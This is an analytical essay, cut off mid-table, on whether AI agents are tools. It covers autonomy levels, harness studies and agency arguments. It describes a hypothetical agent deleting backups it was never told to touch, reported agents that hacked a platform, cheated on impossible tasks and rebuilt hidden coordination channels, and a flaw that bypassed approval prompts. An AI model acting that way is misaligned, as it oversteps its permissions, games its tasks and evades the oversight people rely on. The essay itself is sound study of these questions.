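# Whether AI Agents Working on a User's Goals Are Still Tools

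## What the dispute is about

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a person, works out the steps and carries them out using other software, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. People disagree about whether such a system is still a tool. To see why, suppose a company pays $50,000 a month for rented servers and storage, and its operations manager has to cut the cloud bill by a fifth.

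If she uses a spreadsheet, she pastes in the invoice, sorts it by cost and writes a formula for what the total would be without the machines that nobody seems to use. The spreadsheet does the arithmetic, but she decides what the company can spare and switches it off herself.

With a chatbot, she types the request in plain words and gets back suggestions to turn off idle machines, move old files to cheaper storage, and delete outdated backups. She might never have thought of some of these. Her bill won't change until she acts on them.

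With an agent, she types "cut our cloud bill by a fifth" into a system with access to the company's cloud account and goes home. Overnight, the system lists the machines, reads the usage records, switches off eleven servers that look idle, and moves two years of log files to cheaper storage. It is still short of the target, so it deletes a set of old backup copies, although she had never mentioned backups. That brings the projected bill down to $39,800, and the system stops. *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, in The New Indian Express, gives nearly the same case, in which an AI told to cut a company's computing costs might shut systems down if nobody had restricted its permissions. The AI would be pursuing its objective, not rebelling, and people would have left some limits unstated because they seemed too obvious.

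### The words

The chatbot and the agent may run on the same *model*, meaning a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text using billions of learned numbers called parameters or weights. They differ in the *harness*, the software around the model that runs the loop and supplies memory, permissions, functions to call and stopping rules. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing limits on agents, describes the loop. At each step, the harness gives the model the assignment and the history of earlier calls with their results, and the model produces either the next call or a verdict that the task is complete. An *agent* is a model running in such a loop, and the word does not imply that it has a will of its own.

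Davies (2026), in *a bad tool always blames the workman*, explains agents to office workers by starting with the macro, a recorded series of operations that one keystroke replays. The comparison helps because a macro could also run all night. But somebody recorded the macro's steps beforehand, whereas the model behind the manager's agent produced each step after receiving the results of the last.

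The *goal* was the smaller bill. Shrinking the backup storage was a *subgoal*, which the system adopted as a means to that goal. The manager is the *user*. The *deployer* is whoever connected the system to the cloud account and set its permissions, perhaps the company's IT department. One person can be both deployer and user. The *developer* is the firm that trained the model. A model has *open weights* if its developer has published the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The IT department can run such a model without the developer's knowledge.

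Other writers define "agent" differently. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on saying that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reported that the terminology had still not converged. Its own definition, any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, is so broad that the manager's chatbot would also count as an agent. Among philosophers, Facal (2026), in the symposium report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, describes the concept of agency itself as plural and dependent on context. Whether a product is sold as an agent therefore doesn't settle whether it is a tool.

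"Tool" is the more confusing word because it has two senses. In Willison's formula, a tool is a software function that the model can call, such as one that reads a file or deletes a backup. In the dispute, a tool is an instrument of someone's purposes, as a hammer is. The argument "agents use tools, so they are not tools" fails because it mixes the two senses. From here on, "tool" always means an instrument, and the software that an agent calls is referred to as *external functions*.

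### Two readings of one night

On the **instrument reading**, an agent pursuing a goal that a user assigned remains a tool, however much it does unaided. *Do AI agents have minds?*, a philosopher's essay in Information Age, argues this for subgoals by comparing them to moves in football. A player's aim of running past a defender means nothing without the larger aim of scoring, and by the same argument the purge of the backups means nothing apart from the bill. The system may generate any number of unexpected subgoals, but they all depend on an aim that a person supplied. The essay grants that such systems can wreak havoc, but on this reading an agent that causes an accident is still a tool, just as a car whose brakes fail is still a car. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* considers a much harder case, the break-in of July 2026 in which OpenAI agents under test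 hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. It concludes that the agents were instruments out of control, still pursuing the tasks people had set them, and it would look for real agency in a capacity to refuse. A good part of the reading's appeal is that whoever set the goal and the permissions answers for the result, so nobody can blame the software.

The **control-shift reading** is compatible with nearly all of that. It holds that control moves from the user to the system when the system works unaided for long periods, chooses subgoals and directs its own use of software. This claim does not depend on a theory of minds. The manager gave a seven-word instruction, and the system decided which servers looked idle, which backups the company could lose and when to stop. Those decisions produced both the savings and the damage. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026)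 describes the model as a mediator, at run time, between human intent, the operator's policy, the credentials and the downstream effects. On that account, a security check has to establish not only whose credentials a system holds but also whose authority it exercises, for what task and through what chain of delegation. The manager kept the power to intervene all night but could not use it while she slept. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further, arguing that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, that present agent designs hinder it, and that long use of automation erodes the skills it requires. Their position paper applies findings from research on automation, so it gives a reason to expect users to lose control but does not measure how much any particular user has lost.

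Both readers could have the full log of the night and agree on every line of it, including the model, the permissions, the deleted files and the hour at which the system stopped, yet still disagree about whether the system was a tool, because they are asking different questions. One asks whose purpose the work served, and the answer is the manager's. The other asks who decided what would happen, and for the backups the answer is the system. Both answers are true. The reverse can also happen. A shopping site that ranks sponsored goods first serves the seller's purpose, but the buyer still decides on every purchase.

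An exchange in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this dispute. One correspondent insists that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". The other agrees that the systems have no agency but objects that people deploy them as if they did. No further fact about the machine would resolve their disagreement. Signs that a system pursues ends nobody gave it would sway a defender of the instrument reading, while a defender of the control-shift reading would be swayed by signs that the user followed the work and could have changed its course.

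In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) sorts public talk about AI into three framings. The first presents AI as a *competitor* that displaces people, and she places here the historian Yuval Harari's remark that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". The second presents AI as a *collaborator*, a partner that works beside people and has agency as they do. Margaryan rejects this framing because she holds that collaboration requires parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentional action and moral responsibility. She defends the third framing, AI as a *tool*, which she calls the human-at-the-helm thesis. She writes that agents act with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, and that current machines cannot.

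This is the instrument reading, supported by a definition of agency. But Margaryan also writes that AI *should remain* firmly under human control, which is a demand rather than a description like her claim that AI lacks agency. A system could lack all four features of agency and still run overnight with nobody supervising it. Margaryan partly recognizes this difficulty. She warns against growing dependent on the tools, and recalls that J. C. R. Licklider, whose 1960 paper on "man-computer symbiosis" had people set the goals and computers do the routine work, already admitted that people might stay in the loop more to serve the machines than to be served. Taken seriously, her demand makes human control, the subject of the control-shift question, a condition for calling something a tool at all.

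### How the question changed

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) brought the contrast between tools and agents into the debate over AI risk. In it, Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity devoted to the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the charity had neglected a safer design, an AI that works as a tool. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it.

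Karnofsky wrote the difference out as two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. A "tool AI" then summarises the calculation for the user, including what *A* is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. An "agent AI" executes *A*. In the cloud example, *P* is the saving, *D* is the invoice and the usage records, and *A* might be deleting the backups. The chatbot displays *A*, while the overnight system carries it out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the step that follows, and so could choose to have a program display *A* without executing it. He also thought that a program with no instruction to maximise anything in the world would have no reason to mislead its user.

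Karnofsky's test does not depend on whose goal the system pursues. By his definition, the overnight agent is not a tool, even though its goal is entirely the manager's. His usage is therefore closer to the control-shift reading than to that of people who now say "it's just a tool". In a reply titled *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a reader tried the other definition, on which an agent has its own goals and a tool has someone else's, but immediately got stuck on how, at the level of the machine, a tool ordered to reach a goal differs from an agent programmed with the same one.

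Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that displaying a plan is less safe than it sounds. A chess computer's true reason for recommending a move is a search tree of billions of positions, so the user ends up taking the advice on faith. He added that most software already acts without asking for approval, as a car does when it changes its fuel mix. *Tools want to become agents* argued that for almost any goal, the best plan a clever enough planner could offer would be to turn the planner into an agent. But a commenter there observed that the distinction between tools and agents is clear only at the extremes.

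Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued more practically that people want to reach their destination, not just get good advice about the route. He added that if a human check takes up half the time of a process, improving the other half can at most double its speed, so the case for removing the person grows stronger as the software gets better. This argument has held up best. Willison records that OpenAI released a kit for building agents in March 2025 and a product named "ChatGPT agent" that July. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that Microsoft built its developer conference that year around the "age of AI agents". By 2026, Ethan Mollick wrote in *agency and agents* that AI used to sit in a chat window until someone gave it work, and that this is "no longer always true".

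Karnofsky had been asking which kind of system to build. Once companies sold systems that execute, the question became what a user still controls when a system executes on her behalf. His separation of calculation from execution survives in the loop Willison describes, where the model only requests an action and the harness performs it. A deployer can therefore have the harness show the manager each request and wait for her consent. But the loop doesn't produce a complete plan for her to review first. Karnofsky's tool took its data as fixed and displayed one finished answer, whereas each action in a loop changes the data from which the next one comes, so at six in the evening there was no list of deletions for the manager to approve.

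### Why the label matters for release

That consent step is part of the harness, which is controlled by whoever deploys the model. A developer that hosts its model on its own servers can still refuse a customer, change the model or cut off access. Releasing the weights, the subject of an open letter in July 2026, removes those powers. The developer can publish a better version but cannot recall copies already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model, write a harness without the consent step and give it the credentials to a cloud account.

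If a developer publishes a model that is a passive instrument, this looks much like publishing a compiler, and users are responsible for what they do with it. If the model will choose the steps in a system that runs while its user sleeps, the developer has given away that capacity and can no longer limit it. The word "tool" tends to imply "passive", which can lead to mistaken judgements about release. An agent that works overnight may be an instrument, as Google Maps is, but unlike Google Maps it is not passive. A writer in Social Europe who denies these systems any agency also thinks they could become extremely dangerous instruments, so even a firm believer in the instrument reading may want to hold some models back.

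Anyone judging a particular agent first has to settle whether they are judging the weights, the assembled agent or a single run. They then have to ask whether the agent's goals are its own, who chooses the steps, and whether the user can still follow and correct the work. The next questions are whether agents keep to their assignment and who is responsible for what they did. The choice of how to release the model comes only after these.

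## Deciding what is being judged: the weights, the assembled agent or a single run

Two colleagues are arguing about an AI system that deleted backups overnight without asking anyone. One says that the model is a file of numbers on a disk, and that a file controls nothing. The other replies that it deleted the backups on its own. They could argue for a long time because one is talking about the file and the other about what the system did that night.

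*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) had to distinguish the model weights, the agent and the single run to compare agents on medical tasks, and its definition works for any agent. The harness *h* has three procedures: *C* uses a stored state to build the context, which is whatever the model receives at a given step; *U* executes the model's action and updates the state; and *T* determines when the loop ends. The model *m* turns each context into a probability distribution over possible responses, from which the system draws one. An agent is the pair (*m*, *h*), and each attempt at a task leaves a trajectory, the record of what happened from the first step to the last.

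The weights determine only how the model responds to a given context. They contain no permissions or assignment, and they do nothing while stored on a disk. The assembled agent has permissions, external functions and a stopping rule, but no assigned goal until a user types one. Only a run has an actual goal, a history and the ability to take actions such as deleting a file.

Much of the dispute over tools and agents comes from people judging different objects. Margaryan's claim that machines lack forethought is about AI in general, regardless of the harness around it. The essay in Social Europe bases its verdict on one incident. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 products and uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition. A reader who applies a finding about a product to the weights inside it, or the reverse, will see a contradiction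 that doesn't exist.

People make the same mistake with test scores. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain that people treat a single benchmark score as a measure of the model, of the field's progress, and of the agent they are about to deploy. They argue that only the last interpretation is well defined, because the model and the harness produced the score together.

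### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the best-developed scale for the assembled agent. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the role left to the user. Mitchell and co-authors had earlier graded systems by how much of the program's flow the model controls. Feng and colleagues chose the example products in June 2025.

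| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and requests changes, but may have no way to take over | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Consents to consequential actions and clears obstacles | Devin |
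| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | The AI Scientist |

To show that the level can vary by itself, Feng and colleagues keep the model, the external functions and the computer the same, and give the agent the same request at each level for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user does the research, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports when asked. At level 2 the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits before they divide up the work. At level 3 the agent carries out most of the plan itself but asks which areas of the literature to explore further. At level 4 it returns to the user only for things like a password or consent to the report's format, and at level 5 it delivers the finished report.

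"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability. It also separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, defined loosely enough to cover software. An agent that can call only a calculator has little agency but may run in the background all day without supervision, while one with a browser, a terminal and a file system may still ask its user before every step.

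The manager's system can operate at two of these levels with the same weights. If its harness gives her only a log and an off switch, the agent is at level 5, and the night goes as it did. Suppose the IT department then adds a rule that the harness must hold any request to delete data until she consents. That rule moves the agent to level 4. The model may produce exactly the same request at three in the morning, but she arrives to find the backups intact, a bill still somewhat above her target and a request for her consent on the screen.

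Separability has limits, though, some of which appear in the framework itself. The harness can enforce a rule that pauses every deletion, but a rule that tells the agent to ask before anything "consequential" relies on the model to judge what counts. Feng and colleagues list the reliability of that judgement as an open problem. They also suggest that at level 3 the model's reasoning might determine when to consult the user. Two agents with the same harness could then consult their users at very different rates because their weights differ.

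Their proposed test also makes the level depend on capability again. In an *assisted evaluation*, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success threshold. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, and then more help in each further round until the agent passes. The least involvement the agent needed to pass determines its level. An agent given a better model in the same harness can therefore move from level 3 to level 5 without any designer deciding that it should. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that design limits how far an agent may go without its user, while capability determines whether it gets anything useful done at that level.

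Feng and colleagues would apply the scale through *autonomy certificates*. A developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, with an "autonomy case" containing evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests, then certify a maximum level for that specific combination of model, prompts, external functions and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to renew it. Even adding a function for editing a database might invalidate it, because the agent would have new occasions to ask the user.

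So a certificate could cover the manager's agent as assembled, but not a file of weights, because the next person to download the file may build a different agent around it. A low certified level also would not guarantee low risk. Feng and colleagues observe that if a level 4 agent needs only one click of approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the two carry similar risks.

### A worked classification: OpenClaw

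OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs an agent on a person's own computer and takes instructions through messaging services such as WhatsApp. Peter Steinberger released it under another name in November 2025, and within months it was the most-starred software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main case for a six-axis classification: architecture, security, tool integration (how the agent finds its external functions), execution, level of autonomy, and deployment.

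Each platform gets the category that fits its default or most typical use. OpenClaw gets A1 for architecture because one long-running program contains everything from the loop to the messaging. Its security is S2, the second of four grades, which covers approval prompts, lists of permitted commands and patches made after a flaw is found. It gets T2 because users install add-ons from an open marketplace, E1 because a single agent acts one step at a time, and D1 because it runs on the user's own device.

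OpenClaw gets two grades on the autonomy axis, L2/L4. Li and colleagues adapted this axis from a scale by Interface EU, so its numbers don't match those of Feng and colleagues. At L2 the agent proposes actions and a person approves each one. At L4 it breaks down a complex goal and executes it from end to end, without approval of individual actions. OpenClaw is designed for L2, but users who choose "allow always" for a type of action are in effect running it at L4. It is uncertain how many users do this. Li and colleagues, who credit the finding to a security assessment by Microsoft, write "the majority" of users in the text but "many" in the note to their table.

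The double grade is the most useful part of the profile because the same software can be two different agents, depending on a setting the user controls. Even the L2 grade assumes that the approval prompt works. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in which a saved approval covered only an outer command, so an attacker could replace the command inside it without triggering a new prompt.

None of the six axes describes the model. OpenClaw can run on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini or a model stored on the user's machine, and its profile is the same for all of them. Li and colleagues state that their unit of analysis is the platform, not a run or an application. They have therefore classified a harness with its usual settings. To judge one person's OpenClaw agent, one would still need to know which model it runs on and whether its owner has turned off the prompts.

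### Does the autonomy lie in the harness?

One could argue from cases like these that autonomy lies in the harness and the weights are only a tool, because the level of autonomy depends on the harness. That conclusion would make decisions about release much easier.

The premise has considerable support, since the deployer sets the permissions and stopping rules and the model can only request an action. Zhang and colleagues add that the model has access only to the part of the task's state that the harness puts into the context, and has no memory between steps except what the harness supplies. Long runs depend on the harness providing this information. Wang and colleagues built an experimental harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time, and limited how much input the model could receive. Without the mechanism that summarises old history, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exceeded the limit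 in 67 of 72 attempts at office work in a browser, and its average score fell from 0.44 to about 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the harness affects success. They ran three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard (GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1) in each of three harnesses on 100 software repair tasks. The barest harness did not retry or check results, while the fullest could detect repeated actions and roll back to an earlier state. Moving from the barest to the fullest raised a model's success rate by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while swapping models within one harness changed it by only 2.5 to 5 points.

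Those numbers partly reflect the choice of what to compare. Models picked for their similar scores tend to differ little, while harnesses tend to differ a lot if the range starts with a deliberately poor one. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to long tasks and comparable models, and don't claim the ratio holds elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues made a less selective comparison. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, OpenClaw among them, on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 attempts in all. They then split the variation in average scores into four parts:

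score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation

The interaction term measures how well a particular model suits a particular harness. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for the remaining 18%. The shares varied by task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%.

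The two studies are compatible because each share applies only to the models and harnesses that study tested. Some models also depend on the harness more than others. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across languages, GLM-5.1 completed 78.1% to 79.0% of tasks on the first attempt across four harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.3% in Claude Code, made by the model's own developer, and 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex.

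All of these scores measure success, which is different from autonomy. A model that explains 58% of the variance in medical scores does not necessarily have 58% of the control. But the scores do give some reason to doubt that the weights are an inert part that any harness could make work. If GLM-5.1 does about equally well in four harnesses built by different people, most of what it needs for the work is presumably in the weights.

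Persistence is a clearer case. Wang and colleagues removed the planning mechanism, which shows the model a list of finished and unfinished steps. On the browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B then stopped much sooner. Its median fell from 176.5 turns to 63, and its score dropped by 0.18. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed no clear change in score on those tasks. GPT-OSS apparently needed the harness to keep it going, while Qwen did not, though on clinical calculations Qwen too failed to produce the required output more often. Habits of calling external functions also seem to come with the weights. When the experimental harness required models to call functions through an intermediary, they kept trying to call them directly by name. Qwen did so in 95 of 96 attempts at the calculation tasks.

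This would be consistent with developers training persistence, planning and the use of external functions into their models, but the direct testimony is weaker. An essay on open-source AI from the technology publisher O'Reilly reports the developer Drew Breunig's view that each new version of the leading models moves more of a product's behaviour out of an editable layer and into the weights. His opinion is informed but not backed by measurements, and it mostly concerns personality, defaults and guardrails. The essay also quotes another developer, Addy Osmani, who says that almost nobody he works with adjusts weights, while they rewrite harnesses constantly.

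For a developer about to publish weights, Osmani's remark counts against the inference, though it can sound like support because the harness is where the human choices are being made. If outsiders rewrite harnesses all the time, the developer's own harness does not limit what the published model will do. Li and colleagues count more than 50 forks, rewrites and imitations of OpenClaw within three months of its breakthrough, including NanoClaw, which they list at 700 lines of code.

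A defender of the inference could reply that the same argument would apply to steel, which can become a weapon, yet nobody judges a steel mill by the worst thing a customer could forge. How far that comparison holds depends on how much the customer has to add. If a stranger would need years of engineering to get a model to work unattended overnight, little of the resulting autonomy comes from the weights. If a few hundred lines of freely available code will do, then most of what makes the agent effective was already in the weights, and calling them "only a tool" doesn't help a developer decide whether to release them. The harness sets the level of autonomy, but it doesn't follow that the weights are only a passive part.

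### Which object to judge

When a developer releases weights, the weights are what is being judged, but they can be examined only by building agents from them. The developer should test the model in several harnesses, including the strongest available to outsiders, with the permissions that a careless deployer might grant. The model should be judged by the highest level at which any of these agents still works well. An average would hide that level, as the gap between Claude Opus 4.8's scores in two harnesses shows. Consent prompts in the developer's own product shouldn't count in the model's favour, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

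For a hosted product, the thing to judge is the assembled agent as customers receive it. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card", a standard disclosure that includes the agent's permissions, limits on its side effects and the points where a person must give approval. A reviewer can start from this card and grade the agent twice, once at its default settings and once at the loosest settings a user can choose, because OpenClaw's grades at those two settings are far apart. The agent needs to be graded again when it gets a new model, external function or environment.

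After an incident, the reviewer is judging a single run and needs the goal as the user typed it, the permissions and saved approvals in force at the time, and the log. One bad run doesn't establish a tendency in the weights. In the medical study, repeated runs of the same model in the same harness gave different results even when averaged over a whole set of tasks. The reviewer should therefore rerun the manager's assignment several times in a copy of her cloud account, then change the harness and the model one at a time. If the IT department has since added its rule about deletions, the backups will survive every rerun. The reviewer should still check the log for requests that the harness held back, because a model that keeps requesting the deletion will carry it out in the next harness that lacks the rule.

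## Asking whether the goals are the system's own

Suppose that in the reruns the model requests the deletion of the backups in one harness after another. The operations manager might say that the system was determined to get rid of them. A defender of the instrument reading would answer that the only goal involved was the manager's own goal of a smaller bill.

Enrique Fernández-Macías, a researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues for that answer at length. His September 2026 essay in Social Europe, which called the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in instruments out of control, draws on his working paper *Can machines replace human workers?* (2026). Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

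1. Agency is the capacity to originate one's own goals.
2. Anything with that capacity could refuse a task on the basis of its own values or interests.
3. Today's AI agents cannot refuse on that basis. They pursue the goals that people give them, even absurd ones.
4. So they have no agency, and are very sophisticated instruments.

His evidence about absurd goals comes from the break-in, where at least 30% of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed and the agents cheated instead of objecting. He thinks real agents would have questioned such tasks and would have broken out to be free. The last expectation assumes a lot about what a real agent would want. Many people choose to spend years on puzzles they suspect have no solution.

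The working paper describes agency more broadly. It divides human labour into an operational part, carrying out steps that someone could specify in advance, and an agentic part, interpreting situations, exercising judgement, adapting and innovating. It holds that machines can take over only the operational part. Its historical example is Taylorism, the reorganisation of factory work into small prescribed steps, which suggests that managers typically took the judgement out of a job before machines took over the rest. By this description, the overnight system seems to do agentic work, since it had to judge which servers looked idle. The paper answers that such agency is only simulated, and its whole case for this is that a system with real agency could refuse and resist as workers can.

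### Could the agent have refused?

In a Social Europe essay, Fernández-Macías argues that agency depends on whether someone can refuse an order, not whether they do. This answers the objection that clerks and soldiers carry out absurd orders too, though nobody denies that they are agents. A person who obeys a bad order has to overcome something, perhaps their judgement, their values or plain discomfort, whereas an AI agent, on this argument, has no ends with which the order could conflict.

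This reply changes the test to one that an observer can't apply by reading a log, which can show refusals but not a scruple that someone overcame. The reply is also circular, because it explains the missing scruples by saying that the systems have no ends of their own, which the refusal test was supposed to establish.

A minority of the agents in the break-in declined to take part and described it as unethical and outside the scope of their task. Fernández-Macías attributes the refusals to statistical variation, since the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. He is partly right, because the system draws each response from a probability distribution, so chance helps determine which runs contain a refusal, but chance doesn't explain why the distribution has that shape.

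A researcher could rerun the manager's assignment 200 times, with copies of the backups stored elsewhere in the first hundred runs and no other copies in the second hundred. If the model declined to delete the backups in 5 of the first hundred runs and 60 of the second, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, even though nobody could predict what a single run would do. The model's behaviour would depend on whether the deletion destroys something irreplaceable, which is at least part of what people mean by having a reason. People are inconsistent too. When a clerk refuses a request on Monday and gives in on Friday, his colleagues don't conclude that the refusal was random.

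A worse problem is that the thesis seems compatible with any result. A defender could say that agents that never refuse lack agency, that occasional refusals are random variation, and that agents that always refuse were trained to by the developer. For refusal to work as a test, defenders have to say beforehand what pattern would change their minds. A fair candidate would be refusals that follow one kind of reason, persist when someone rewords the request, extend to situations unlike anything in training, and make the system give up a reward that it otherwise pursues. Premise 3 would then be an empirical claim, and it might well be true of current systems, but without such a standard it is part of the definition of agency.

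### The plot-extender argument

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay in *Noema*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on refusal. A chess engine can beat any human without ever registering that a game is pointless, because its makers fixed the goal in advance and every situation it will meet is a legal position. People's plans, however, keep failing in ways nobody foresaw. When that happens, a person can consider whether the failures are technical obstacles to a sensible plan or signs that the plan makes no sense. Clarifying a plan in this way makes it the person's own and makes them responsible for it.

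They argue that language models are "plot extenders". The context starts a story, and the model continues it from within, following its momentum. The model cannot experience the story itself as having become absurd, so it cannot question the story or take it over as its own. People also carry on thoughtlessly with plans they inherited from others, but they can stop. On this view, connecting a model to a body or to external functions doesn't by itself remove the model's limitation.

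On this account, the manager's seven-word instruction about the cloud bill starts a story about a diligent engineer saving money, and deleting old backups is a plausible next step in that story. The system, on this account, could never wonder whether the saving was worth losing the company's protection against a disk failure.

This fits the agents' persistence with impossible tasks rather well, but their training would also explain it. According to the Social Europe essay, training had reinforced the hacking and the coordination, so the agents rebuilt both after a clean-up had wiped their communication channels. The logs would look much the same whether a system could not question its assignment or had been rewarded in training for pressing on.

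Agents also sometimes question their instructions. The consultant-level agents in Feng and colleagues' scale stop to ask users for their preferences. Archer and Suhendra could reply that an engineer who objects is a familiar character too, so the model is still extending a plot. That may be true, but if the theory covers both agents that object and agents that don't, it doesn't help predict what an agent will do overnight.

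The bolder version of the plot-extender argument, which predicts that agents will carry on with plans that have stopped making sense, is more useful to a deployer. He could test it by leaving a notice in a test account that the company will close the account tomorrow, then asking the agent to reduce next year's costs. If the agent reads the notice and still deletes files to save money, the prediction was correct. If it stops and asks, the argument needs some revision.

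Archer and Suhendra also think that the usual fear of rogue AI is self-contradictory, because it involves an intelligence that is fully general yet unable to notice when a command has become absurd. They may be right about that imagined machine, but a system doesn't need general intelligence to delete backups, and one that cannot notice absurdity is riskier to leave alone with a company's data than one that can. They grant that such systems still pose risks.

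### Where goals come from

A goal can have an outside cause and still be one's own, as when a woman hates waste because her parents hated it. If a goal counted as one's own only when nothing outside put it there, people would fail the test along with machines. Castelfranchi (2011), in slides for a conference talk on autonomy, listed where goals come from. Evolution supplies some at birth, and designers can build in or impose others. Agents learn new means by imitation or accident, and pleasure and pain can help create new ends. People also adopt goals from orders and norms.

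So "originate" has to mean something weaker than causing a goal from nothing. The Noema essay has the most promising definition, that a goal becomes one's own when one can examine it and then keep or drop it. This preserves a difference between the manager and her system if the system cannot do that. But the argument would then depend on whether a system can reflect on its goals, which has to be checked for each system, and where the goals came from would no longer matter much.

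An older distinction, from Castelfranchi's *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, is easier to apply. A system has *executive autonomy* if it can decide for itself how to reach a goal, and *motivational autonomy* if it also has goals of its own. Castelfranchi treats both as relations, so a system is autonomous from a particular party, with respect to a particular goal, in a particular context. The overnight system had much executive autonomy from the manager over ways to reduce the bill, at least while she slept, but showed no obvious motivational autonomy from her. An agent that stops working for its user because it would rather do something else would have both.

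Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno drew the line in nearly the same place, with a hierarchy of objects, agents and autonomous agents. In their scheme, an agent is an object with goals, and an autonomous agent is an agent with motivations, from which it can generate its own goals. Any object counts as an agent while somebody is using it, because it then serves that person's goal. The manager's spreadsheet is an agent while she is working in it, and her overnight system is an agent but not an autonomous one.

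These definitions resolve part of the dispute. Feng and colleagues' five levels grade executive autonomy, while Fernández-Macías denies that AI systems have motivational autonomy, so an agent could be at the highest level and still have no goals of its own. A system can also be both an "agent" and a "tool". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) observes that computer science treats agents as instruments that augment people's capacity, whereas an agent in law extends the legal personality of the person it acts for. The New Atlantis' *B.S. Jobs and the Coming Crisis of Meaning* calls an AI agent a "secondary agent", which acts on its own but pursues goals its user sets, and compares this to working in a bureaucracy.

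Training, however, can produce aims that neither the user nor the developer chose. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example of a sycophantic language model that adapts its answers to the user's political leanings. Its goal might be to please the user or to get more reward. The user didn't ask for flattery, and the developer presumably didn't want it. It may have developed because people gave higher ratings to answers they agreed with. The coordinated hacking that training reinforced in OpenAI's agents is a more serious example.

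Even if a system originated no goal, it doesn't follow that it serves its user's goal. A landslide originates no goals, but it isn't a tool, because a tool has to serve somebody's purpose. A habit that training created by accident may not serve anybody's purpose either.

A defender of the instrument reading can reply that a system with accidental aims is still a tool, just as a car that pulls to the left is still a car, though neither the driver nor the manufacturer wanted the fault. That seems right, but the instrument reading is not evidence that a system has no such aims. A driver who knows about the pull corrects for it, whereas a manager who reasons that her system has no goals of its own, and so must be pursuing hers, will not look for a fault. Unlike the user's goal, an aim instilled by training is in the weights, so it is present wherever they are used.

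### Testing for an agent by its behaviour

Two groups of researchers, most of them at DeepMind, have tried to define agents mathematically, and neither definition depends on who supplied the goal. A thermostat is a good first case. A harder one is a *coding agent* instructed by a programmer to fix a program that fails one of its automatic tests.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some things mechanically and others by attributing beliefs and desires to them. They treat these as competing hypotheses about a record of inputs and outputs. On the *device* hypothesis, the system follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs. On the *agent* hypothesis, it chooses outputs that do well, perhaps imperfectly, by some goal. There are many possible rules and many possible goals, so each hypothesis is a weighted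 mixture. Let *M_d* be the probability that the mixture of devices assigns to the observed outputs, and *M_g* the probability that the mixture of agents assigns to them. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *M_g* / (*M_g* + *M_d*)

One test of this method used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, it reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. Even so, there are about 10^14 deterministic rules it could follow. If it is an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

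| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
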